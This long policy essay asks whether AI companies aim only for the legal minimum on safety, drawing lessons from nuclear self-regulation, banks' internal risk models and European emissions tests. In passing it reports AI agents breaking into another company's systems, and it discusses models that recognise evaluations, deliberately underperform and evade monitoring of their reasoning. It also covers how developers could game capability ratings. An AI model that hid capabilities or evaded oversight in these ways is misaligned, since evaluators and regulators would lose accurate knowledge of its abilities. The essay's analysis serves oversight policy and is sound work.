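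In January 1988, after the shutdown, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO, 1988) wrote privately to a special committee of Philadelphia Electric's board. The letter traced the history of the "serious performance problems" at the plant and in the company's head office, and recommended changes. The company's president soon resigned, and its chairman retired early. Few regulators could have had so much influence over a company's management. But INPO had known about the decline for more than two years, and the plant kept running until the NRC shut it down.

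### Did the plants go beyond the regulator's minimum?

The best-known account of INPO, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, is favourable. It describes a "surprising success of self-regulation", in which the industry developed a shared idea of how a responsible operator behaves and its members held one another to it. Rees calls this communitarian regulation. The title refers to the industry's motive. Another accident anywhere could have ended the industry, so every company was hostage to the worst one. Rees does not think INPO could have succeeded alone, because its persuasion worked partly through the backing of the NRC, as at Peach Bottom.

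The plants did improve. In 1980 the average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the early 1990s it had about one. Each shutdown means that something has gone wrong, and it puts stress on the equipment. The NRC set no limit on these shutdowns in those years, so the plants over-complied in at least this respect. American reactors also produced more of their potential output, rising from 56 percent in 1980 to 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000.

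It is much harder to know how much of this INPO caused. Every plant joined, so there are no similar plants outside the system to compare them with. The NRC was also rewriting its rules at the time, and *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* credits those reforms with helping to make the industry relatively safe. Utilities also had a commercial reason to prevent unexpected shutdowns, because a reactor sells no electricity until it restarts. The second condition for floor-targeting, that exceeding the floor earns nothing, therefore did not fully hold.

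Critics say the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own inspectorate, gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) an excuse to do less. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), from the Project On Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, takes its title from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". In 1985, for example, the NRC let INPO's accreditation of training programmes stand in for its own rules. A federal appeals court held in 1990 that Congress had required binding rules.

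Critics also complain about INPO's secrecy. Utilities may speak more frankly to inspectors who won't publish what they hear, but residents near a plant can't see its score. A campaign group sued to obtain INPO reports that the NRC held, and lost in 1992.

Peer inspection also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had been growing for years, and neither INPO's teams nor the NRC's inspectors had caught it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) reviews two decades of cases in which a plant's safety culture broke down, and argues that the NRC had the same problem among its own staff, many of whom did not trust their managers.

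The critics make a strong case against relying on INPO in place of a regulator, but a weaker one against the claim that plants became more reliable than the law required. The most plausible reading is that INPO raised standards while operators also had other reasons to improve. A regulator could close their plants, they shared insurance costs, and uninterrupted output was valuable.

### Would the same pressures work on AI companies?

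The number of firms explains little of the contrast between the two industries. There were fewer carmakers than nuclear utilities, yet only the carmakers narrowed their safety efforts to what the crash test measured. Four other features of the nuclear industry seem to matter more, and AI companies share only part of the first.

An accident at one nuclear company hurt the others because the public and politicians did not distinguish much between them. This is partly true of AI companies too. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) recounts that after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in the summer of 2026, other developers disclosed worrying events of their own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. But an AI company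 can gain from a rival's accident, because businesses can move to another AI model within days. Households in Pennsylvania could not switch to another utility's reactor after Three Mile Island. AI companies also have no mutual insurer, and no law makes them pay for one another's disasters. Whether an accident at one AI company hurts the others depends mostly on whether it is bad enough to lead to new laws for all of them.

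The largest difference between nuclear utilities and frontier AI developers is that the developers compete with each other. In the 1980s each utility had its own territory, so it lost nothing by teaching another how to run a reactor. Frontier developers sell similar products to the same customers and try to hire the same researchers. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from 1,386 of their employees, says the companies face "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

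Utilities could also usually recover the cost of safety. State commissions set electricity prices high enough to cover spending they judged prudent, plus a return for investors, and no competitor could undercut a utility that spent more. AI companies have no such guarantee. But many American plants have sold their power in competitive markets since the late 1990s, and INPO has survived. Guaranteed prices may have mattered more for starting the system than for keeping it going.

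Peer inspection would be the hardest feature to copy. An engineer on loan from a neighbouring utility could go anywhere in a plant, because the way to run a control room well is not a trade secret. A Google researcher who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would learn how OpenAI trains its models, and much of the company's value lies in those methods. AI companies would therefore need inspectors from outside the industry.

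Amodei has proposed something of this kind. Evaluators from an independent group such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. He cites as precedent the bank supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. According to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic committed to the arrangement in September 2026 and has since begun it. These evaluators could see more than INPO's visiting teams, but they would lack INPO's other tools unless someone also compared the companies' results, showed them to the chief executives, and made bad results cost the companies money.

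### The Frontier Model Forum and a planned standards authority

The AI industry's closest counterpart to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum publishes reports on good practice, helps fund safety research, and lets members share information about vulnerabilities and threats. This sharing resembles an important part of INPO's work, telling every plant what went wrong at one of them. But the Forum does not inspect or score its members, insurers do not use its judgement to set premiums, and a company can belong to it while doing no more than the law requires.

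Three of the founders want something stronger. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies plan to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

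According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of that report, the authority is intended to support outside testing of models before release, write incident-reporting rules, specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The founders had not decided whether the authority would test models itself. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, and some people in the industry fear that the authority's standards will shut out competitors. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another body would solve much, since companies and policymakers sometimes create institutions to answer public worry.

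The companies modeled their plan on FINRA, the self-regulator of American stockbrokers (Stan 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). FINRA differs from their plan in that the law requires brokers who deal with the public to join it, and a federal agency supervises it and can overrule it. An AI authority without either feature would be weaker than FINRA, and weaker than INPO backed by the NRC.

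The nuclear critics' worry that an industry body could displace the regulator is also relevant to AI. According to 李, the White House considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an order, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

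### Calls to slow down, and one delay

Leaders of a competitive industry rarely ask to go slower. On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed the same day that a slower pace was needed (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*).

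Under Amodei's three-step plan, each company would first admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would later seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic could take only the first step alone. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Competition law is an obvious obstacle, because rivals who agree to delay their products can look like a cartel. Having few firms makes such an agreement easier to reach, but it also makes the agreement look more suspicious.

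In November, Amodei followed with proposals for legislation, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to help build the next one. OpenAI also has a pacing proposal, which *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses along with a suggested yardstick based on how well a model predicts text.

Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said in the announcement that no incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic also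 decided, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

No American law required any of this, so the delay is an example of a frontier developer exceeding the legal minimum, at some apparent cost. But it is a single example, which Anthropic itself chose and announced. The company was also asking for legislation that would bind its rivals, much as the cleaner paper mills welcomed rules that made their competitors spend money.

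Forecasters expect the six-week delay itself to have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates a median effect of two to three days in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates it. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continued while the training run was delayed.

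Waiting periods have a larger effect in the same model. A 14-day wait, applied by companies throughout the coming period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their figures do not independently confirm the estimates above.

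A short delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic used the six weeks to fix real weaknesses, which these forecasts do not measure. To judge that, an outsider would need to know what the company changed before training began, which the embedded evaluators might be able to find out.

The cost to Anthropic is also uncertain. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Share prices move for many reasons, so one morning's rise is weak evidence. But if investors tolerate restraint or even reward it, companies are less likely to aim for the legal minimum than the open letter's account of competitive pressure suggests.

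Amodei says that competition for staff also rewards responsible practices. When candidates choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. This pressure would be a rough substitute for the meeting of nuclear chief executives in Atlanta. The evidence for it comes from Amodei, whose company benefits, and it can work only on practices that job candidates know about.

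### How little six firms can prove

When an industry has few firms, it is much harder to tell what a law did. Suppose observers score six AI companies on safety before and after a law that has no effect, so that each score is equally likely to rise or fall. The chance that all six fall is (1/2)^6, or 1 in 64. There are six ways for exactly five to fall, so the chance that at least five fall is 7 in 64.

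| Result among six firms | Chance if the law has no effect |
|---|---|
| All six fall | 1.6% |
| Five or more fall | 11% |
| All six move in the same direction | 3% |
| Five or more move in the same direction | 22% |

Even if a law had no effect, five or more of six companies would cut back after it about one time in nine, assuming each was as likely to cut back as not. A headline saying that most of the industry had retreated after the law could therefore be accurate even if the law didn't cause the retreat.

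An observer could also miss a real effect just as easily. Suppose a law leads firms to fall back, so that each of six firms has a 70 percent chance of a lower score. All six would fall only 12 percent of the time, and five or more 42 percent of the time, so an observer who waited for at least five to fall would usually miss the effect. With 251 firms, the same 70 percent chance would produce about 176 lower scores, while chance alone would almost never produce more than 150.

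These figures assume that the companies act independently, but they hire from one another, copy one another's policies and react to the same news. If one company led and the other five always followed, all six would fall half the time, and together they would provide no more evidence than one. Tracking many practices also makes a coincidence more likely. With ten unrelated measures, there is about a 15 percent chance that all six companies fall on at least one, even if the law has no effect.

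In the passenger-side tests, six of the seven SUVs received a lower grade than on the driver's side and none received a higher one. Counting those grades would prove little, because every SUV started with the top grade on the driver's side and none could improve on it. AI companies' ambitious promises from before the laws may be a similarly high starting point.

The crash tests were convincing because engineers compared two sides of the same car, found a gap far larger than ordinary variation, and could point to a second test in which the gap disappeared. An observer could make a similar comparison within a single AI company. If the company tested its models thoroughly for the dangers listed in a statute but neglected a similar danger that was not listed, the contrast would be informative even if no other company did the same. However, the observer would need to see both kinds of testing,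 and companies have little reason to publish testing that nobody requires.

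## Banks that measured their own risk, and the difficulty of measuring AI capabilities

IIHS engineers could crash a car and measure the damage without the carmaker's help. Regulators of AI mostly depend on the developer to tell them what its models can do. Bank supervisors have had the same problem for about two decades. They let the largest banks estimate the risk of their own loans, and those estimates help determine how much capital each bank must hold. Economists have since compared the estimates with what happened to the loans.

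### How a bank's estimate lowers its own minimum

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders lose before its depositors and other creditors lose anything. Regulators require each bank to hold capital worth at least a set share of its risk-weighted assets. To calculate these, the bank multiplies each loan by a percentage, the risk weight, which is meant to be higher for riskier loans. Under the first international agreement, Basel I, ordinary corporate loans all had a risk weight of 100 percent. With a minimum of 8 percent, a bank that had lent €100 million to companies needed €8 million of capital, however likely the companies were to default.

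Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let a bank use its own model to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. A fixed formula turns that estimate into a risk weight. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, calculate that if a bank lowers its estimate for a company from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the risk weight falls by about 30 percentage points. Suppose the bank has lent the company €100 million and the weight was 90 percent to begin with. The capital it needs for the loan changes as follows:

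Before: €100 million × 0.90 × 0.08 = €7.2 million

After: €100 million × 0.60 × 0.08 = €4.8 million

The bank needs a third less capital for the same loan. The saving is smaller for riskier borrowers because the formula flattens as risk rises. Lowering an estimate from 3 percent to 2.5 percent cuts the weight by only about 8 points, which would save €0.64 million on a loan of this size.

A bank that is short of capital can meet the legal minimum by raising more capital, lending less, or lowering its own estimate of how risky its borrowers are.

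### Estimates that were accurate until they counted

Before German supervisors approved a bank's model, the bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years and that the model neither over- nor underpredicted defaults. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank made estimates that affected its capital requirements for some loans and estimates that had no such effect for others.

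Behn and colleagues used this overlap to study the 45 German banks, out of 1,603, that adopted the new approach. They compared the two groups of loans from 2008 to 2012.

| | Loans where the estimate set the capital | Loans where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest to highest year | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average risk weight | 49.0% | 61.6% |
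| Average interest rate | 8.9% | 7.7% |

Where nothing depended on the estimates, the banks predicted defaults well in the first year and slightly overestimated them afterwards, but they underestimated defaults in all five years where the estimates determined their capital requirements.

The two groups contained different loans, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks at once, with one loan under each system. Two banks judging the same company in the same year should reach similar risk estimates, but the estimates were lower when they determined how much capital the bank had to hold. The gap was 22 to 45 percent, depending on what else the comparison adjusted for.

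The banks seem to have known that these loans were risky, because they charged higher interest on them, even compared with other loans to the same company in the same year. This part of the evidence is weaker because Behn and colleagues had to infer the interest rates from repayment patterns and company accounts, which they could do for only a fraction of the loans. A bank with little local competition could also charge more for reasons unrelated to risk.

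They therefore ran another test. Under the formula, a small cut in an estimate saves the most capital when the borrower already looks safe, so banks trying to save capital should have lowered those borrowers' estimates most. Among borrowers with below-average estimates, the banks underestimated defaults by about one percentage point more when the estimates set their capital. The difference was not significant among riskier borrowers. The mismatch between risk weights and actual losses was also worse where banks could estimate more of the formula's inputs themselves. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022), the version published in the Journal of Finance, adds that banks with more to gain underreported more.

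The most worrying detail for AI is that these risk models had passed a three-year check. A test can be accurate while nobody has a stake in the result and become inaccurate once a legal duty depends on it, so a developer's record of honest testing is less reassuring than it seems.

### Banks that were short of capital

*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) used American data to compare several banks' risk estimates for the same loan. The data covered 14,870 syndicated loans, which several banks share, with estimates from 15 very large banks between 2010 and 2013. The paper used the median estimate for each loan as the benchmark.

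Banks with less capital reported lower risk. A bank with little capital could estimate risk a full percentage point lower than one with plenty, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by about a third. The pattern remained when Plosser and Santos adjusted for each bank's usual tendency to estimate high or low, which means that a bank's estimates tended to fall relative to other banks' when its own capital fell. The link was concentrated in loans to private companies, about which outsiders know least.

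*Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) suggests that the problem is less widespread. It also covers syndicated loans, at nine large American banks. Estimates for the same loan varied a lot, but only a few banks were consistently high or low, so much of the disagreement was probably honest.

The German and American results also conflict. In the American study, Plosser and Santos found that banks short of capital understated risk more for risky borrowers, while in the German one, Behn and colleagues found the most understatement for safe borrowers. Both teams explain their result with the same capital formula. Behn and colleagues argue that a small cut in estimated risk saves the most capital on a safe borrower, and Plosser and Santos argue that a bank needs a bigger cut to save the same amount on a risky one. The studies differ enough that both could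 be right, but because the formula can explain either pattern, fitting it is weaker evidence of motive than each team suggests.

Evidence from banks' trading desks doesn't depend on this formula. Each bank reports a loss that its trading portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in 100. If the figure is accurate, losses will exceed it an average of 0.63 times in a quarter of 63 trading days. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted the days when losses exceeded the reported figure at large American, European and Canadian banks from 2002 to 2013. The average was 0.09 a quarter before the financial crisis, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards. The average for the whole period, 0.54, was close to 0.63 only because the banks had been far too cautious in calm years and far too optimistic in the crisis.

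Any bank's model could fail in a crisis, so Begley and colleagues adjusted for each quarter's conditions and each bank's normal record. They still found that when a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more bad days in the next quarter, about twice the usual total. They also compared banks on either side of a penalty threshold. A bank with five or more bad days in a year faces closer scrutiny and a higher capital charge, so a bank with four has a strong reason to be careful, while one with five has already incurred much of the penalty. Banks just past the threshold had almost five times as many bad days in the following quarter as banks just short of it.

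A bank can underestimate its risk without entering a false number. It has to decide, among other things, how much past data to use and which simulation method to run. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, found that banks with little capital chose less conservative methods. A supervisor may find each choice defensible even when together they produce an estimate that is too low.

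### Why most banks hold more capital than they must

*Banks' regulatory risk tolerance* (Juselius, Ponte Marques and Tarashev, 2025) studied 17 American and 17 euro-area banks over 68 quarters and found that they consistently held more capital than the rules required. If banks simply aimed for the legal minimum, they would hold just over the required amount.

Banks hold capital above the minimum partly as a safety margin, just as paper mills stayed below their permit limits. Losses can reduce a bank's capital unexpectedly, and a breach can lead to restrictions on dividends or, under the older rules, the loss of its licence. As this explanation predicts, banks with less stable capital aimed for more headroom after the crisis, though not before it. In a policy brief on this research, Juselius, Marques and Tarashev (2025) give market pressure as a second reason. A bank that looks weak may have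 to pay more to borrow well before its supervisor intervenes.

After the crisis, regulators required banks to hold more capital but softened the penalties for a slight breach. The banks' target headroom above the minimum fell by about two percentage points on average, and it tended to fall further at banks whose requirements had risen most. The banks' capital ratios still rose, but by 25 percent less than if they had kept their old headroom targets.

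Because the penalties changed at the same time as the minimum, this comparison can't separate their effects. *The impact of capital requirements on bank capital*, by Albertazzi, Marques and colleagues, uses a cleaner comparison. Euro-area supervisors require extra capital from banks whose size and importance put them above a threshold, so banks just above and just below it should otherwise be similar. The banks offset about half of the extra requirement by reducing the capital they voluntarily held above what was required, according to a summary by Travaglini (2025), a co-author.

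So a higher minimum made banks safer, but by much less than the size of the increase suggests. If AI companies now do more than the law requires, a stricter law may likewise change their behavior less than expected, because they may already do some of what it requires.

A bank's headroom also depends on its own estimates of risk. Take the €100 million loan again, and suppose the bank has €10 million of capital behind it. With a risk weight of 90 percent, its capital ratio is 11.1 percent. With a weight of 60 percent, the ratio is 16.7 percent. The lower weight increases its headroom above the 8 percent minimum from 3.1 points to 8.7, although the bank has raised no new capital. A bank can therefore appear to be over-complying because it has underestimated its risk.

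European banks' estimates of default risk now look cautious on the whole. *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026) compared estimates with outcomes using data that the EU's banking regulator collected from 2017 to 2024. On average, the estimated chance of default was 1.5 times the actual default rate. Some of that gap may reflect a run of years with few defaults, because the estimates are supposed to describe a long-run average. Some banks were also too optimistic. At the tenth percentile of banks, estimates were only about half the actual default rate.

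They could check the banks' estimates by comparing them with the number of companies that defaulted. Suppose a bank estimates that each of 1,000 companies has a 1 percent chance of defaulting within a year. It should expect about 10 defaults, and if the estimate is right, the chance of 16 or more is slightly less than 5 percent. A year with 20 defaults would suggest that the estimate was too low. This test assumes that companies default independently, but in a recession many fail together, so it flags too many banks. It put 16.7 percent of lending to small and medium-sized companies in categories whose estimates were too low. When Casellina and colleagues allowed for defaults that cluster, the share fell to about 3 percent.

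That share has been falling, probably because banks have better data and now add larger margins of caution. The international rules have also limited how much a bank can gain by using its own model. Banks can evidently measure their own risk without understating it, at least when supervisors can count the defaults every year.

### How OpenAI decides what a model can do

AI developers make a judgment similar to a bank's estimate of its own risk when they decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's statutory framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets three tiers each for cyberattacks, for biological and chemical weapons, and for loss of control over the model itself. For biological and chemical weapons, a Tier 1 model offers little more help than a search engine, or minor help to experts. A Tier 2 model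 gives meaningful help to a novice with basic training who wants to make a known threat. A Tier 3 model helps an expert develop a dangerous new one, or can carry out the whole process without a human once connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI has no comparable tiers for the use of AI to manipulate people, because it considers the science too immature.

Nobody can test directly whether a novice could make a weapon with a model's help, so OpenAI tests the model on related skills and decides in advance what score would suggest that a threshold may be near. A low score can help rule out danger, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has crossed the threshold, because answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. OpenAI then considers other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model and tests by outside organisations. The final decision is a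 "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

Rating a model's capabilities takes judgment when tests disagree. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which reports safety tests of a programming model, includes two tests of biological troubleshooting. Every model that OpenAI compared scored above the typical human expert's 22 percent on virology questions, but below the typical expert's 42 percent on open-ended questions about common laboratory procedures. OpenAI treats its recent models as "High" in biology, the level at which its voluntary safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, calls for special safeguards. Someone who gave more weight to the laboratory test could have argued for a lower rating.

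Developers also make smaller choices, such as how to score refusals, that resemble a bank's choice of simulation method. A model may refuse to answer a dangerous question that it could have answered. In one biology test, an earlier OpenAI model refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30 percent of the time, so its score understated its capability. OpenAI takes the cautious approach of counting refusals as correct when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, but a developer that wanted a lower rating could quietly count them as wrong.

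A bank supervisor who has a bank's estimate can recalculate the risk weight because the formula is public, but outsiders can't recalculate a developer's holistic judgment. However, the German banks could see from the fixed formula exactly which estimates were worth lowering. A developer that uses judgment can also take account of evidence that a formula would ignore, including evidence that its own tests are out of date.

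### A model that OpenAI could not rule out as dangerous

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI considers a model High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of serious software flaws. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do either, but it chose the higher rating because it could not rule out the possibility.

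From past attacks that caused severe harm, OpenAI had concluded that attackers need three skills, and it used one test for each.

| Skill | Test | Main weakness of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Professional-level hacking puzzles | The puzzles follow scripted paths and test isolated skills |
| Working consistently | Attacks on copies of real web applications | Flaws in web applications matter less than flaws deeper in a system |
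| Carrying out a whole attack | A simulated computer network | The network has no defenders and is tidier than a real one |

OpenAI would consider a model High only if it reached the required level on all three. Earlier models had each fallen short on at least one (GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, was not consistent enough), but GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three.

The new model showed little or no improvement over GPT-5.2-Codex on two of the tests. It did no better on the puzzles, and it scored 90 percent against 87 on the web applications. OpenAI ran 34 web application challenges three times each, for 102 attempts. With a true success rate of 90 percent, chance would typically move the score by about 3 points. OpenAI considered other evidence too, so the rating may not have depended on this difference, but tests this noisy can't reliably separate a model just above a threshold from one just below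 it.

Requiring a model to pass every test before it is rated High also makes a dangerous model easier to miss. Suppose a model has all three skills and each test has a 90 percent chance of detecting the skill it measures. If the tests err independently, the model passes all three only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73 percent of the time. A developer that followed the rule mechanically would underrate such a model about one time in four. A developer that wanted to avoid the higher rating could do so without falsifying a result, by adding a harder fourth test, raising a pass mark, or emphasising that the tests were unrealistic. OpenAI's list of weaknesses is accurate, but a less cautious company could have used the same list to justify not rating the model High.

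OpenAI used its discretion to be more cautious, although critics alleged that the same release breached California's SB 53. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several developers made a similar choice in 2025, adding safeguards to models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons.

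This caution is evidence against the idea that AI companies always use uncertainty to do less. But the companies still released the models. The higher rating required safeguards and caused customers some inconvenience, and it may even have advertised the models as capable. The banks that underestimated risk most tended to be those with the most to gain from it. By analogy, a developer would find it harder to be cautious when the next rating up would keep a finished model off the market, especially if the company is short of money or behind its rivals.

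### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can behave differently when someone is testing it, whereas estimating a borrower's chance of default doesn't change that chance. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and to exploit loopholes in the tests. As a result, developers could fail to detect dangerous abilities before they release a model.

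A model that recognises when it is being tested will look safer than it is if it behaves well only then, and less capable than it is if it deliberately does badly. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control already allow for both recognition and deliberate failure. A Tier 1 model may recognise that it is being evaluated if prompted to consider this, and may subtly underperform if told to. A Tier 2 model can reliably escape detection across a variety of evaluation methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning.

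This creates a circular problem, because a model that had reached Tier 2 could by definition be good at hiding it. OpenAI partly allows for this by treating any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound. But a developer can't tell from a lower bound how much higher the true level might be.

Models' ability to recognise tests would be a problem even if every developer were honest. It also weakens outside checking, a remedy that worked for banks. Supervisors could compare a bank's estimates with defaults the bank did not control, but an outside evaluator who tests an AI model may see the same misleading behaviour the developer saw.

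### Perplexity, a number that outsiders could check

One response is to replace judgment with a single measure. For example, alongside OpenAI's pacing proposal, Mowshowitz discusses a measure based on how well a model predicts text. Regulators could use such a measure to decide when a developer must strengthen its safeguards.

The standard measure of this ability is perplexity. The model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to each token before seeing it. If the model gives the whole passage a probability P and the passage has N tokens, then

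perplexity = (1/P)^(1/N)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better prediction, so a capability limit would be a perplexity that models may not go below without stronger safeguards.

Such a limit would be easy to game, because predicting text is only part of what makes a model capable. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at breaking into computers, for example, without making it better at predicting text. A company close to the limit could therefore keep improving its models without changing the official number, so the limit would give AI companies a reason to focus on improvements it didn't measure.

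Even the calculation of perplexity leaves room for choices. Suppose two models each give a sentence a probability of 1 in 1,024, but one splits it into five tokens and the other into ten. The first has a perplexity of 4 and the second a perplexity of 2, although they predicted the sentence equally well. Regulators could fix this by measuring perplexity per character. They would also have to choose the text, keep it out of the training data, and decide when in training to measure the model.

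Two of the conditions for floor-targeting conflict here. Outsiders with access to the model could check fairly easily whether a company met a perplexity limit. But perplexity would be a poor proxy for danger, and companies would have a strong incentive to exploit the difference. A holistic judgment lets a careful developer stay closer to the real aim, but outsiders can see only that the developer ran some tests and announced a rating. If the rating is too low, the company can comply on paper with weaker safeguards than the model requires, and the official record would not show the shortfall. German banks similarly met their capital requirements with estimates that were too optimistic.

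Supervisors could borrow a method from Plosser and Santos, who compared several banks' risk estimates for the same borrower in syndicated loans. Several evaluators could rate the same AI model separately, without seeing the developer's conclusion. Supervisors could then look for developers whose own ratings were consistently lower than the evaluators'. The evaluators would need versions of the model without its usual refusals, and enough time to draw out what it can do. A developer could then no longer lower its own rating without anyone noticing, though the evaluators could all still be wrong if the model recognised their tests.

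## European car emissions tests, and rules that age faster than they are revised

AI companies replace their best models every few months, which might make them less likely than other firms to aim for the legal minimum. Firms need time to learn what a rule measures, and if the technology keeps changing, they may never settle on a level to aim for. But fast change could also make the minimum less effective, because a standard that is hard to meet this year may be very easy for next year's models. European carmakers show what firms do when they have plenty of time to learn a rule, since regulators used essentially the same laboratory test on their cars for about two decades.

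### A test that carmakers learned

In the old test, the New European Driving Cycle, a professional driver drove a car on rollers through a fixed series of speeds and accelerations while instruments captured the exhaust. A separate test measured how much resistance the car would meet on the road by letting it coast to a halt. Regulators last amended the procedure in the 1990s.

At first the carbon dioxide figure mattered mainly for labels and advertising. In 2007 the EU announced that by 2015 each carmaker's new cars would have to average no more than 130 grams per kilometre, with looser targets for firms that sold heavier cars. Several countries also began to base car taxes on the figure. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, calculate that carmakers would have owed an average fine of €1,250 per car if they had changed nothing.

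Carmakers could lower their measured emissions without improving the cars they sold. The rules did not expressly forbid modifying the test car, so carmakers removed optional equipment to save weight, taped over the seams in the bodywork, took off side mirrors and over-inflated the tyres. They could also tune an engine to run efficiently at the exact speeds used in the test. Carmakers paid the third parties that ran the laboratories. American rules were much more explicit about the condition of the test car.

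The table's figures for new European cars come from *From Laboratory to Road*, a study by Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019) for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group. The researchers estimated emissions on the road from the fuel use that German drivers reported to a website.

| Year | Official figure (g/km) | Estimate on the road (g/km) | Road above official |
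|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2002 | 167 | 181 | 8% |
| 2003 | 166 | 181 | 9% |
| 2004 | 164 | 180 | 10% |
| 2005 | 163 | 182 | 12% |
| 2006 | 162 | 181 | 12% |
| 2007 | 159 | 180 | 13% |
| 2008 | 154 | 178 | 16% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% |
| 2010 | 140 | 169 | 21% |
| 2011 | 136 | 168 | 24% |
| 2012 | 132 | 167 | 27% |
| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% |
| 2014 | 123 | 165 | 34% |
| 2015 | 120 | 164 | 37% |
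| 2016 | 118 | 163 | 38% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

Official emissions fell by 30 percent between 2001 and 2017, but road emissions fell by only 10 percent. Tietge and colleagues combined 15 sources, covering about 1.3 million cars in eight countries, and estimated that the gap between them grew from 8 percent to 39 percent. Drivers who report their fuel use online may not be typical, but the gap widened in all 15 sources.

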